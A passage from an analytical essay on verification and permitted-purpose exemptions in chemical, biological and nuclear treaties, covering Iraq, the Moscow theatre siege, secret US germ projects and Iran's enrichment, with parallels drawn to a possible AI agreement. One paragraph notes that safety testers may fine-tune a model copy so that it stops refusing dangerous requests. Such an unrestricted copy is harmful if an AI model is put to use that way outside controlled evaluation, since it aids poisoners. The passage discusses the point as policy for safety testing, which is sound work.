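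The Council refused an investigation but made no finding on whether anyone had broken the treaty. Russia said its questions remained open and took them to the next review conference, whose final document did not mention them. Arms Control Law discusses one possible remedy, letting a large majority decide such disputes instead of requiring consensus. It concedes that the result would be a collective judgement and not a statement of fact.

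### Iraq's duty to account

When Mexico's ambassador explained his abstention, he contrasted Russia's draft with the inspection commission that the Council had created for Iraq in 1999. Iraq is the main case in which the Council placed the burden of proof squarely on the suspected state.

Resolution 687, which the Council passed in April 1991 after the Gulf War, required Iraq to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, its stocks of agents and the facilities for developing and making them, along with ballistic missiles that could fly further than 150 kilometres. Iraq had fifteen days to declare the locations, amounts and types of all of these. It also had to admit inspectors to those sites and any others the inspectors named. A plan the Council approved later that year also required Iraq to report regularly on its dual-use plants.

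Resolution 687 also made Iraq bear the consequences of inconclusive evidence. The embargo on its exports would end only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed all the required steps. If inspectors could not account for several tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, that doubt was enough to keep the embargo in place, even without proof that Iraq had used the medium for weapons. Any permanent member could block a decision to lift the embargo.

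Resolution 1441 of November 2002 found Iraq already in "material breach" of its obligations and offered it a final opportunity to comply. Iraq had thirty days to submit an accurate, full and complete declaration of its weapons programmes. The declaration had to include chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq claimed had nothing to do with weapons, so that inspectors could judge the claim. False statements or omissions, together with a failure to cooperate, would be a further material breach.

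The three questions from the start of this section have clear answers for Iraq. The test was whether it had disarmed and accounted for its programmes, it had to produce the evidence, and the decision went against it if the evidence fell short. But the rule came from the Council's power to bind a state it regards as a threat to peace, and it applied to one country that had just lost a war. States joining the BWC or the CWC have not accepted a rule this severe.

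A duty to account also has a cost, because a state can fail it innocently. A government that destroyed its weapons without witnesses or records cannot prove that it did so. The failure is a good reason to keep inspecting and a poor reason to conclude that weapons exist, and after the 2003 invasion American-led search teams found no stockpiles in Iraq. (Nuclear inspectors can keep the two conclusions apart by reporting that they are unable to verify peaceful use.)

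### How the United States words its findings

Each state judges the others for itself, so the way it words a doubt matters. The US State Department's yearly report, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements and Commitments*, includes findings on biological weapons. The firmest in the 2021 to 2024 editions are on Russia and North Korea, which the department assesses have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating Articles I and II of the BWC. Article II requires members to destroy any biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes.

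The finding on China is more guarded. The reports express concern about Chinese research that has both civilian and military applications, but say the United States does not have enough information to determine whether China eliminated a programme that the United States judges it once had. They therefore leave open whether China is in breach. On Iran, the reports refer directly to purpose, and assess that the country has not abandoned its intention to research and develop biological agents for offensive use.

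For years before 2021, the department instead wrote that Russia had not satisfactorily documented whether it had destroyed the remains of the Soviet programme or diverted them to peaceful purposes. This wording treats documentation as the holder's job, although the BWC does not oblige a state to prove that it has destroyed anything, as Goldblat complained. The Soviet case shows why a government might still insist on documentation, since the Soviet Union had falsely declared that it held no banned agents or weapons.

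Intelligence agencies use "assess" for judgements that may rest on incomplete evidence. The public reports include little of the material behind these judgements, so outside readers cannot tell how much of the change on Russia came from new evidence. A finding of insufficient information can also stand for decades, because the BWC provides no inspections that could confirm or remove it.

Bijl and colleagues propose a common scale for graded findings of this kind. Because direct proof of hostile intent is practically impossible, they would rate each laboratory from 1 to 4 on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, and average the scores. A laboratory would score worse if it lacked safeguards or records, including a justification for the quantities it stores. A score in the top tier could be grounds for a formal investigation, but a bad score would not be an accusation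 of making weapons.

This gives the holder a reason to produce evidence without making silence a breach. It would probably work better against carelessness than against a deliberate programme, because a well-run weapons laboratory could have trained, vetted staff and thorough internal paperwork. If it scored 4 on both technical risk and transparency but 1 on both oversight and negligence, its average would be 2.5, halfway between the tier for research that is likely peaceful and the tier for clear violations of safety and security norms.

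## How are permitted purposes written, and where have they been stretched?

The CWC lists its permitted purposes in four groups in Article II(9), while the BWC has only the phrase "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The exemptions for law enforcement and protective work have caused serious disputes. In 2002 Russian forces ended a theatre siege with an opioid gas, which only the CWC's law enforcement exemption could have made lawful. In 2001 American journalists revealed that US agencies were copying parts of a germ weapons programme, which the government defended as protective work.

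### The four groups

Nearly all the world's toxic chemicals fall within the CWC's first group of permitted purposes, "industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical or other peaceful purposes". The law professor Abram Chayes, the biologist Matthew Meselson and Justin Smith described Article II(9) as an exclusive list in a 1994 statement, which appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings volume *Convention on Chemical Weapons* (1996). A purpose outside the four groups is therefore not permitted. But "other peaceful purposes" leaves the first group open, so a museum that gasses the moths in its carpets has a permitted purpose even though the list does not mention museums.

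The exemption for protective purposes is narrower, covering only those "directly related to" protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons. Testing gas masks with a few grams of mustard gas fits that description. A thousand gas shells kept to deter attackers might also protect a country's people, but only indirectly, through the threat to use them. The BWC does not qualify the word "protective" in this way, though the next words, "or other peaceful purposes", imply that protective work must itself be peaceful.

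Armies may also hold toxic chemicals for military purposes that have no connection with chemical weapons and do not depend on using the chemicals' toxicity "as a method of warfare". For example, hydrazine is poisonous, but its toxicity plays no part in its use as rocket fuel.

The last group is "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Unlike the protective and military groups, it has no conditions of its own. The word "including" implies that law enforcement covers more than riot control, but the text does not specify how much more. The BWC has no exemption for law enforcement.

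### Wording that widens or narrows an exemption

A closed list of permitted purposes requires drafters to predict every legitimate use, while an open list can cover new uses but also makes it easier for a government to invent a false one. The CWC's list is open for civilian purposes and closed for military and police purposes, where a false claim would do more harm.

Words such as "solely" and "primarily" can matter as much as the list of purposes. The CWC requires states to declare sites that they have used "primarily for development of chemical weapons". A site that spent a third of its time on nerve gas and the rest on pesticides might escape that duty, although the nerve gas would still be illegal. "Solely" makes a treaty stricter when it limits an exemption and weaker when it limits a ban. If a treaty exempted laboratories that worked solely on medicine, one weapons contract would end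 a laboratory's exemption. If it banned equipment designed solely for weapons, equipment also designed for a civilian use would fall outside the ban. The US government reads the CWC's rule on equipment for chemical munitions in the second way.

Drafters can also cap the amount an exemption allows, as the CWC does with its one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals. But the same limit applies to every country, and a tonne is far more than a small country needs for testing gas masks.

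A duty to declare gives other states something to check. CWC members must name every chemical they hold for riot control and give its formula. They do not have to state amounts, so other members can judge the type but not the quantity. Chayes, Meselson and Smith pointed out a larger gap, which is that a state does not have to declare a chemical at all if it holds it for law enforcement but not for riot control.

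Members can also neglect their reporting duties. In UNIDIR's 2002 collection, the political scientist Alexander Kelle reported that only a minority of members had given the OPCW the required information about their protective programmes.

### Is tear gas a chemical weapon?

Before the United States ratified the CWC in 1997, US negotiator Stephen Ledogar told the Senate that riot control agents were not chemical weapons. The treaty defines these agents separately, as unscheduled chemicals that rapidly cause irritation or disabling effects "which disappear within a short time" after exposure ends. It also forbids members to use them as a method of warfare, which in Ledogar's view was the only restriction on them.

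Chayes, Meselson and Smith replied that this would let an army fill any number of howitzer shells with tear gas and break the treaty only if it fired them. Tear gas counts as a toxic chemical under the CWC because it causes temporary incapacitation, so under the general purpose criterion the shells are chemical weapons unless they are meant for one of the four groups of permitted purposes. They have no industrial or medical use, and police do not use artillery for riot control. Training soldiers to work in gas might justify a few shells but not a stockpile.

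The general rule is better read as covering tear gas, even though the treaty also bans its use in war separately, because the definition of toxic chemicals does not exclude riot control agents. The three authors wrote that the United States had long maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover tear gas, and that negotiators added the separate ban to prevent the same argument about the CWC.

The authors also proposed limits on the law enforcement exemption:

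- A state would have to be enforcing its own law where international law lets it do so, normally on its own territory or with the consent of the state concerned.
- A use that would otherwise count as a method of warfare would not qualify, since a government in a civil war could otherwise gas rebels and call it policing.
- Police could use toxic chemicals on people only if the chemicals met the definition of a riot control agent. The one exception would let a state carry out a court's death sentence with any chemical outside Schedule 1.

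They offered the third limit as an interpretation of the types and quantities test. It is the most open to dispute, because the drafters could have restricted the exemption to riot control agents and did not. CBW Events wrote in 2019 that some of the CWC's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident". CWC members did not adopt the proposals. Soon after the proposals were made, events in Moscow showed why the third limit mattered.

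### The Moscow theatre siege

In October 2002 about forty armed Chechen separatists seized a Moscow theatre with more than 800 people inside and demanded that Russia withdraw its troops from Chechnya. On the fourth day Russian special forces released an anaesthetic aerosol through the ventilation system, stormed the building and killed the separatists, but 129 hostages died, nearly all of them from the aerosol. Russia's health minister said the drug was a derivative of fentanyl, an opioid that doctors use as an anaesthetic and painkiller. British scientists later found two fentanyl derivatives in samples from survivors.

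Hostage-taking is a crime in Russia, and the theatre was on Russian territory, so the operation looks like law enforcement in the ordinary sense. But it might not have met the limits that Chayes and his colleagues proposed, because the gunmen belonged to one side in a war, and those limits would have banned any use of toxic chemicals against enemy fighters, including irregular ones.

The type of chemical was a bigger problem. An anaesthetist in a hospital adjusts the dose for each patient and watches their breathing. When a drug is released into a theatre, the dose each person receives depends on where they sit and how long they stay, and its effect depends on their health. The forces storming the building also need the drug to act fast enough to stop anyone detonating a bomb. A dose large enough to incapacitate everyone that quickly will probably kill some of them.

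Russia's defenders could reply that most of the hostages survived and that the gunmen had explosives. The European Court of Human Rights, applying a different treaty, held in 2011 that the decision to use the gas had not violated the right to life, but that the badly planned rescue had. The OPCW never ruled on whether the operation broke the CWC.

### The decision on aerosols that act on the brain

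Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to settle the question for the future. *Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement* (2021), a joint statement by the effort's supporters, describes more than a decade of advocacy. The supporters submitted a draft decision to the OPCW's Executive Council in October 2019, and the full membership voted on it on 1 December 2021.

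The result was the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It states that the aerosolised use of these chemicals, which act on the brain and spinal cord, "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The members relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin as aerosols and do not meet the definition of riot control agents. The decision does not apply to other permitted purposes, such as surgery, or to other methods of delivery, such as injection. The members also asked the advisers to keep reviewing the science.

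The OPCW's report of the session lists 85 states in favour, 10 against and 33 abstaining. China, Iran and Russia voted against, while India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa abstained. The decision needed two-thirds of the members voting, not counting abstentions. If abstentions had counted, it would have fallen one vote short.

Opponents argued mainly about procedure and rights. In Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), China, Iran, Russia and Syria maintained that the CWC lets each state choose its own method of law enforcement. They said the decision was really an amendment and had no legal effect. The procedure mattered because a single negative vote can block an ordinary amendment to the CWC, and ten states voted against this decision.

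Some abstaining states also had procedural concerns. The State of Palestine (2021) said it did not oppose efforts to prohibit these aerosols. Pakistan's ambassador regretted the loss of consensus (Quinn, 2021, *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). South Korea's delegate answered the main objection by arguing that the decision created no obligations and only identified a common understanding of the existing rule.

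South Korea had the stronger argument on the text. States were never free to choose any method they liked, because the types and quantities test already applied to law enforcement. But calling the understanding "common" overstated the agreement, since 43 of the 128 states that took part had not voted for it. According to TASS, the Russian envoy thought the decision would have no political or practical consequences.

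The envoy also complained that the decision did not identify the banned chemicals, and said there were about 10,000 such substances with uses in farming, medicine and other fields. Dando (2020), a specialist on chemical and biological weapons, noted that Russia had earlier proposed an extensive study to define terms such as "central nervous system-acting chemicals". Clearer definitions would help police forces tell whether a particular mixture was covered, but would matter less to farmers and doctors, since the decision restricts only law enforcement.

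*Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents* (Lokmat Times, 2021) quotes a US official saying that countries could no longer hide offensive work "under the guise" of law enforcement. The decision came nineteen years after the siege and did not deal with tear gas launchers. The *NGO Statement on Regulation of Law Enforcement Use of Toxic Chemicals* (2021) asked members to determine which of these launchers the CWC prohibits, after police had used one that fired salvoes at protesters.

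### Copying weapons in order to defend against them

The BWC's exemption for protective work came under scrutiny on 4 September 2001, when Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, disclosed secret American projects in the *New York Times*. The projects mimicked the main steps that a state or terrorist would take to create a biological arsenal. There were three:

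- In Project Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, a small bomb designed to scatter germs. Officials said that it lacked a fuse and other working parts, and the tests used no live germs.
- In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon team bought ordinary commercial equipment and assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert, to find out whether terrorists could do so unnoticed. The team made harmless bacteria that behave like anthrax.
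- In Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had genetically modified, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The White House called the research purely defensive and consistent with international agreements (RFE/RL, 2001). The Pentagon's spokeswoman said at a briefing that the United States had always complied with the BWC (transcript in International Information Programs, *U.S Meeting Biological treaty Obligations, Defense Says*, 2001). The practical case for the work was reasonable, because vaccine makers cannot be sure that a vaccine stops a modified strain without testing it against that strain, and investigators looking for a hidden factory need to know what one looks like.

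Clear Vision was the hardest project to defend. The BWC's exemption for protective purposes covers germs and toxins, but its separate ban on weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile purposes has no exemption. The government could argue that it had designed its model for a test, not for hostile purposes. Critics could answer that the model copied the design of a weapon, whatever its builders wanted it for. The treaty's wording allows both readings, so the outcome depends on whether "designed" refers to the device or to its maker's plans.

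Two days after the disclosure, Rosenberg and Leitenberg (2001) criticised American policy in a *Los Angeles Times* article, *Who's Afraid of a Germ Warfare Treaty?*, arguing that no defensive measures could protect civilian populations from biological weapons. If so, "protective" would be a poor description of research on making such weapons. Their claim about defence is too strong for anthrax, which does not spread from person to person and which antibiotics can treat if doctors act early. It is more persuasive for a new contagious disease.

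The secrecy was a better reason for concern. BWC members had agreed to exchange information on their defence programmes every year, but the American declarations had not mentioned these projects. If American inspectors had found the same three projects in Iraq, Washington would probably have treated them as evidence of a weapons programme. Outsiders cannot test a government's claim that its work is defensive if the claim rests on its intentions. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, noted that the reports came weeks after the United States had rejected a protocol to strengthen enforcement of the BWC. Even so, few governments protested.

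The CWC's tighter wording would not have resolved the dispute, because all three projects were arguably "directly related to" protection. A rule that allowed copies only of known threats would have permitted the Soviet bomblet and the Russian anthrax strain but excluded the Nevada factory, which made nothing dangerous. A quantity limit would not have covered the factory's harmless bacteria or a bomblet without germs. Requiring governments to declare such projects in advance would have helped more, as would an explicit rule on whether protective research may include building delivery devices. But a public account of which strains defeat a vaccine would also help an attacker, so governments might have to make some declarations in confidence.

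### Exemptions in an AI agreement

Suppose governments agreed to ban developing AI systems to break into other people's computers or to design weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Developers would still need to test their models for those abilities, companies to search for flaws in their own software, and medical researchers to study poisons and viruses.

Safety testing resembles Project Jefferson. To find out how much a model could help a poisoner, testers have to try to get that help from it. They may also fine-tune a copy to stop it refusing, since a criminal who stole the model could do the same. That copy is more dangerous than the original, and an exemption for "safety research" would let its owner keep it indefinitely.

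A narrower exemption would cover tests "directly related to" the risks of a particular model. It could require testers to notify a regulator in advance, keep the altered copy on isolated computers and delete it afterwards. Deletion would replace a limit on quantity, which would do little to control software that anyone can copy in minutes. However, deletion would prevent other researchers from repeating a test on the same copy, and small university groups might be unable to afford the isolated computers. Limiting the exemption to particular models would also exclude research on dangers that no existing model poses, though that research may give the earliest warning.

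For cyber defence, the most useful precedent is the proposal to limit law enforcement by jurisdiction. The word "defence" alone is too loose, because a government can use it to describe breaking into a foreign network to watch for attacks. The exemption could instead cover only tests on systems that the tester owns or has the owner's permission to test. Inspectors could check this fairly easily, since permission normally leaves a record.

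The burden would fall on people who do useful work without permission. Independent researchers often find flaws in products without asking the manufacturer, and police sometimes break into servers that criminals use to control infected computers. Drafters could let researchers test a product on their own equipment and let police act under a court warrant. A warrant from one country would not settle whether police could break into a server in another.

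Medicine is the hardest exemption to narrow, because treatments can be poisons. Nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, was one of the first chemotherapy drugs, and doctors still use it to treat a cancer that affects the skin. An exemption that excluded every model that designs toxic molecules would therefore exclude some cancer research. An exemption for models used "solely" for medicine would leave out a general-purpose model that a hospital had adapted, because the model has many other uses. If the exemption said "primarily" instead, a small weapons team could hide inside a large drug project.

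A better wording, based on the types and quantities test, could exempt only the data and abilities that the stated medical task requires. A model that reads X-rays does not need training on how to make viruses more contagious. A vaccine project may need a model that predicts which mutations would let a virus escape immunity, so a regulator could approve such projects one by one. These reviews would slow vaccine research, and during an epidemic a delay of a few weeks could lead to more deaths, so the agreement would need a faster procedure for emergencies.

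## What happens when peaceful use is a treaty right?

An exemption leaves some activities outside a ban. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, goes further and calls peaceful nuclear energy an "inalienable right". Iran relied on that right while enriching uranium close to weapons grade, and other governments have argued with it for more than twenty years about what the uranium was for.

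### How Articles II, III and IV fit together

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* separates the five states that exploded nuclear devices before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from all other members. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices". This ban is object-based and, like the test ban, makes no exception for explosives that a state calls peaceful.

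Article III requires the same states to accept safeguards. These are the records, measurements and inspections the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to explosives. They cover all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, wherever it is.

Under Article IV, nothing in the NPT affects the right of all members to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states to help others get the bomb.) Members also have a right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, so Article IV also gives them some claim to other countries' help.

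A state that starts making a bomb loses the protection of Article IV. Article IV does not mention Article III, which left room to argue that a state could break its safeguards agreement and keep the right to peaceful use. In 1995 the members adopted a declaration that added Article III to the conditions, but they did not amend the treaty.

The CWC also gives its members a right to make and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes, but the types and quantities test limits that right. The NPT has no such test, so a state can hold far more enriched uranium than its reactors need, and the size of the stock alone does not put it in breach of Article II.

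### The dispute over enrichment

Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually in gas centrifuges, which spin a uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapons designers prefer about 90 per cent, and the same centrifuges can produce either.

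Article IV does not mention enrichment. According to *What's Intent Got to Do With It?* (Jonas and Braunstein, 2018), the drafters left it out on purpose. The nuclear-weapon states did not want to recognise a right to enrich, and the other states did not want to give one up, so they settled on words that both sides could present at home as a victory. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a lecture series, also describes the Article IV right as largely undefined where it concerns the production of nuclear explosive fuels.

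States that claim a right to enrich can cite Article IV's use of the word "production" and its lack of a list of forbidden technologies. In 2010 the NPT's members also agreed to respect one another's fuel-cycle policies. Opponents of the claim stress the words "in conformity with". The strictest version of their view, which Jonas and Braunstein attribute to Robert Zarate, excludes from the right any technology that could help a state without nuclear weapons make them.

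Jonas and Braunstein also quote a compromise proposed by the lawyer Eldon Greenberg. He would presume that an activity is for weapons if its risks are great, it has no reasonable civilian justification and safeguards might not work on it. The state could probably overturn this presumption by proving that the activity is not for weapons. Greenberg's rule would bring the NPT close to the BWC's "no justification" standard, but NPT members have never adopted it.

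The broad reading fits the text better. But it gives a state less than it seems to, because a right to enrich does not oblige anyone to sell centrifuges. Supplier countries restrict these exports. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment in its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Some states without nuclear weapons call this unequal access "nuclear apartheid".

The meaning of "peaceful" is also unsettled. A submarine reactor is military but is not an explosive device, so Article II does not forbid it. Jonas and Braunstein report that the United States has long taken "peaceful" to mean "non-aggressive", and they argue that the country should stop counting submarine fuel as a peaceful use.

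### The Foster criteria

During the negotiations, other governments asked the United States what "manufacture" meant in Article II. William Foster, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate the American answer in July 1968. *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, quotes his statement in full.

Foster did not offer a definition, because the United States doubted that any definition could cover every case. He said facts indicating that an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive device "would tend to show non-compliance". His examples were building a prototype bomb and making components that "could only have relevance" to one. Putting an activity under safeguards would help to allay suspicion, but would not settle whether the activity was lawful.

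He also said that enriching uranium and stockpiling bomb-usable material "in connection with a peaceful program" would not in themselves breach Article II, as long as both were under safeguards.

Purpose matters less under the NPT than under the CWC, where it determines whether a drum of chlorine is a weapon. The NPT bans the device itself, and under the Foster criteria purpose is evidence that a state has begun to make one. A component used only in weapons is enough to show that purpose, but a centrifuge hall also has peaceful uses, so its purpose has to be established from other evidence.

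In *What Does Article IV Mean?* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton concluded that Foster's Senate testimony allowed almost anything short of building a bomb, if it was done under safeguards and with peaceful intent. He added that nobody can determine that intent in practice, and he conceded that a paragraph of testimony hardly settles a question of international law.

### How close lawful work can come to a bomb

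Latent capability is the ability, acquired through lawful activity, to make a weapon quickly. The IAEA measures it partly by the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

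Most enrichment work comes at the start, because about seven of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235 and the centrifuges have to remove most of the rest.

| Share of uranium-235 | Atoms left for every seven of uranium-235 | Work towards 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% (natural) | 1,000 | None |
| 3.67% (reactor fuel) | 190 | 64% |
| 20% | 35 | 90% |
| 60% | 12 | 98% |
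| 90% (weapons grade) | 8 | All |

The last column gives separative work, the standard measure of the work a centrifuge does, assuming that the plant's waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235.

Suppose a state has 170 advanced centrifuges that each do about five units of separative work a year. Starting from natural uranium, it would need about six years to produce one significant quantity at 90 per cent. Starting from 60 per cent, it would need a month or two. It would still have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working device, which these times do not include.

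States can also leave the NPT fairly easily. Under Article X, a member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A state could therefore lawfully build up its stock of nuclear material, give notice and then build a weapon. North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, though it had also broken its safeguards agreement while it was a member.

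### Iran's purpose, from 2002 to 2021

In 2002 an exile group revealed that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Inspectors later established that Iran had also imported uranium, tested centrifuges with it and separated some plutonium without reporting any of this. In September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, found that these failures were non-compliance with the safeguards agreement. The Board also cited an "absence of confidence" that the programme was exclusively peaceful, but did not find that Iran was making a weapon. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council.

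The US State Department had already gone further in August 2005, when it concluded that Iran was breaching Article II and quoted Foster to argue that purpose counts. Its evidence was the programme's breadth and secrecy, its hidden purchasing networks and its lack of a reasonable economic justification. The department's general warning signs included a programme that made little sense for peaceful purposes but a great deal of sense for weapons, which is close to a types and quantities test.

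Iran answered that it wanted fuel for power reactors and that Article IV protected the work. The Iranian newspaper Iran Daily still complains that other countries distrust the peaceful programmes of non-nuclear states.

Later evidence partly supported the American view. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iranian military bodies had worked on nuclear weapons until autumn 2003. In 2015 the IAEA assessed that Iran had coordinated work relevant to nuclear weapons before the end of 2003, with some scattered activity afterwards. But the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear whether Iran has ever breached the NPT, because the treaty has no procedure for deciding the question and experts disagree about whether a breach can be inferred from intentions.

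From 2006 the Security Council required Iran to suspend enrichment, even though it acknowledged Iran's rights to peaceful use under Article IV. The UN Charter gives the Council's binding decisions priority over other treaties.

In 2015 Iran and six major powers agreed on numerical limits instead of settling the argument about purpose. For a period of years, Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of it in gas form and use no more than 5,060 centrifuges to enrich it. Inspectors could check these limits without deciding what Iran intended, and the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to them. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. By late 2024 its stock was more than ten times the agreed limit.

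Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021 and built up a stock of hundreds of kilograms. Some research reactors use highly enriched uranium, but Iran has no civilian need for that much. Under the BWC's test, a stock of that type and size would be very hard to justify. Under the NPT, it was evidence of Iran's purpose, and governments could still disagree about what it proved. Even a trace of more highly enriched material could have an innocent explanation. When inspectors found particles enriched to 83.7 per cent in an underground plant, Iran said it had made them unintentionally, and the IAEA closed the matter in 2023.

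### Acting when the material cannot be verified

The IAEA's Board can act without settling such arguments. INFCIRC/153, the IAEA document on which Iran's and most other safeguards agreements are based, defines the aim of safeguards as detecting diversion to explosives "or for purposes unknown". An inspector who finds that 30 kilograms of enriched uranium are missing does not have to show where they went.

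Under Paragraph 19, if the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", its Board may report the state to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The Board must consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. No Board member has a veto, but the permanent members of the Security Council can use theirs once the case reaches the Council.

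This moves most of the burden to the state that holds the material. If the state stops giving information, the IAEA cannot verify the stock, and paragraph 19 lets the Board act on that alone. The BWC has no such consequence for silence, and it also lacks the declarations and measurements that paragraph 19 depends on.

The Board's finding against Iran on 12 June 2025 likewise did not depend on intent. Inspectors had found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared, and Iran had suggested sabotage as a possible explanation. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report, records the Board's conclusion that Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance.

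Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. Iranian officials accused the IAEA of giving the attackers a pretext. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran ended that agreement in November.

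Just before the attacks of June 2025, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At that level about 42 kilograms contain one significant quantity, so the stock would have been enough for ten. Nobody outside Iran has verified where it is now. Inspectors also do not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June. They were due to visit it the next day, when the attacks began.

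Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in a war that began on 28 February 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its report of 13 November, the IAEA said, in words very close to paragraph 19, that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material.

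Iran blamed the failure on the attacks against it. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible meant blaming the victim instead of the aggressor (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Another Iranian official had said that inspectors could not return to damaged sites until the war ended for good and Iran's other conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

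Iran has a point. A rule that requires no proof of intent also ignores why inspectors were shut out, and the IAEA itself called the situation unprecedented. Bomb damage explains why nobody can safely enter a collapsed hall, but it is a weaker excuse for sending no written account of the material. The IAEA had received information only about the Bushehr power station. A failure to verify is not evidence that Iran has diverted anything, and in October the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there were no signs that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged sites.

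### Why other governments trust Japan

Japan has enrichment and reprocessing plants and owns about 44 tonnes of plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. Between eight and nine tonnes are in Japan, and the rest is in Britain and France. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the plutonium in Japan alone would be enough for about a thousand.

The civilian justification for this stock is not especially strong. Japan planned to burn the plutonium in a new kind of reactor, but the programme failed, and only a few of Japan's ordinary reactors can use it. Japan looks worse than Iran on quantity alone, and China has repeatedly criticised the stockpile.

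Most governments nevertheless accept that Japan's purpose is peaceful. Since 1999 Japan has applied the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access and more information. Iran has applied it only for limited periods. Every year since 2004 the IAEA has concluded that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Japan publishes how much plutonium it holds, and in 2018 it promised to reduce that amount. A 1955 law limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes, and the alliance with the United States gives Japan less reason to want its own weapons.

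Japan has had discrepancies too. In 2003 its officials reported that a reprocessing plant at Tokai had produced about 200 kilograms less plutonium than expected over about 25 years, a shortfall of 25 significant quantities. They later explained most of the gap, largely as plutonium that had gone into waste. The same shortfall in a country with a record of concealment would have caused an international crisis.

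Iran and Japan therefore differ mostly in their records and alliances. Iran can fairly object that Article IV does not rank members by their alliances. But the IAEA's yearly conclusions depend on inspections, which Iran has restricted, so they reflect more than Japan's alliance with the United States. Even a government whose purpose is trusted can change it, and if Japan's did, it would still have its plutonium.

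### A right to peaceful AI

Many governments would probably want something like Article IV in an AI agreement. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 declares that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Such a right might also persuade countries with no leading AI companies to accept inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the IAEA and the OPCW both encourage membership by supporting peaceful uses, and suggested that an AI agreement could do the same by sharing safe applications.

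An inalienable right to peaceful AI would weaken the purpose test. Suppose a government trains a model to find security flaws in software and says it is for defence. Under a "no justification" standard, the government would need a good explanation for the model's abilities. With the treaty right, other states would have to show that the purpose was hostile. If the drafters also copied the "fullest possible exchange" clause, a state could challenge export controls on AI chips as a breach of the agreement.

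Drafters could reduce the damage by granting a right to use AI but no right to develop the most capable models. Countries without such models would rely on foreign suppliers for access, as many countries with power reactors do for enriched fuel. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan in case a supplier fails. But governments dislike this dependence. Iran often points out that it invested in a French enrichment plant in the 1970s and never received the fuel it expected. Dependence could be riskier with AI, because a company can cut off access to a model far faster than a reactor runs out of fuel.

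Latent capability would also be harder to control in AI. A state with uranium enriched to 60 per cent still has physical work to do before it has a weapon, and inspectors may have weeks to notice. A state that used its right to build a model for finding software flaws could use that model for attack as soon as it was ready for defence.

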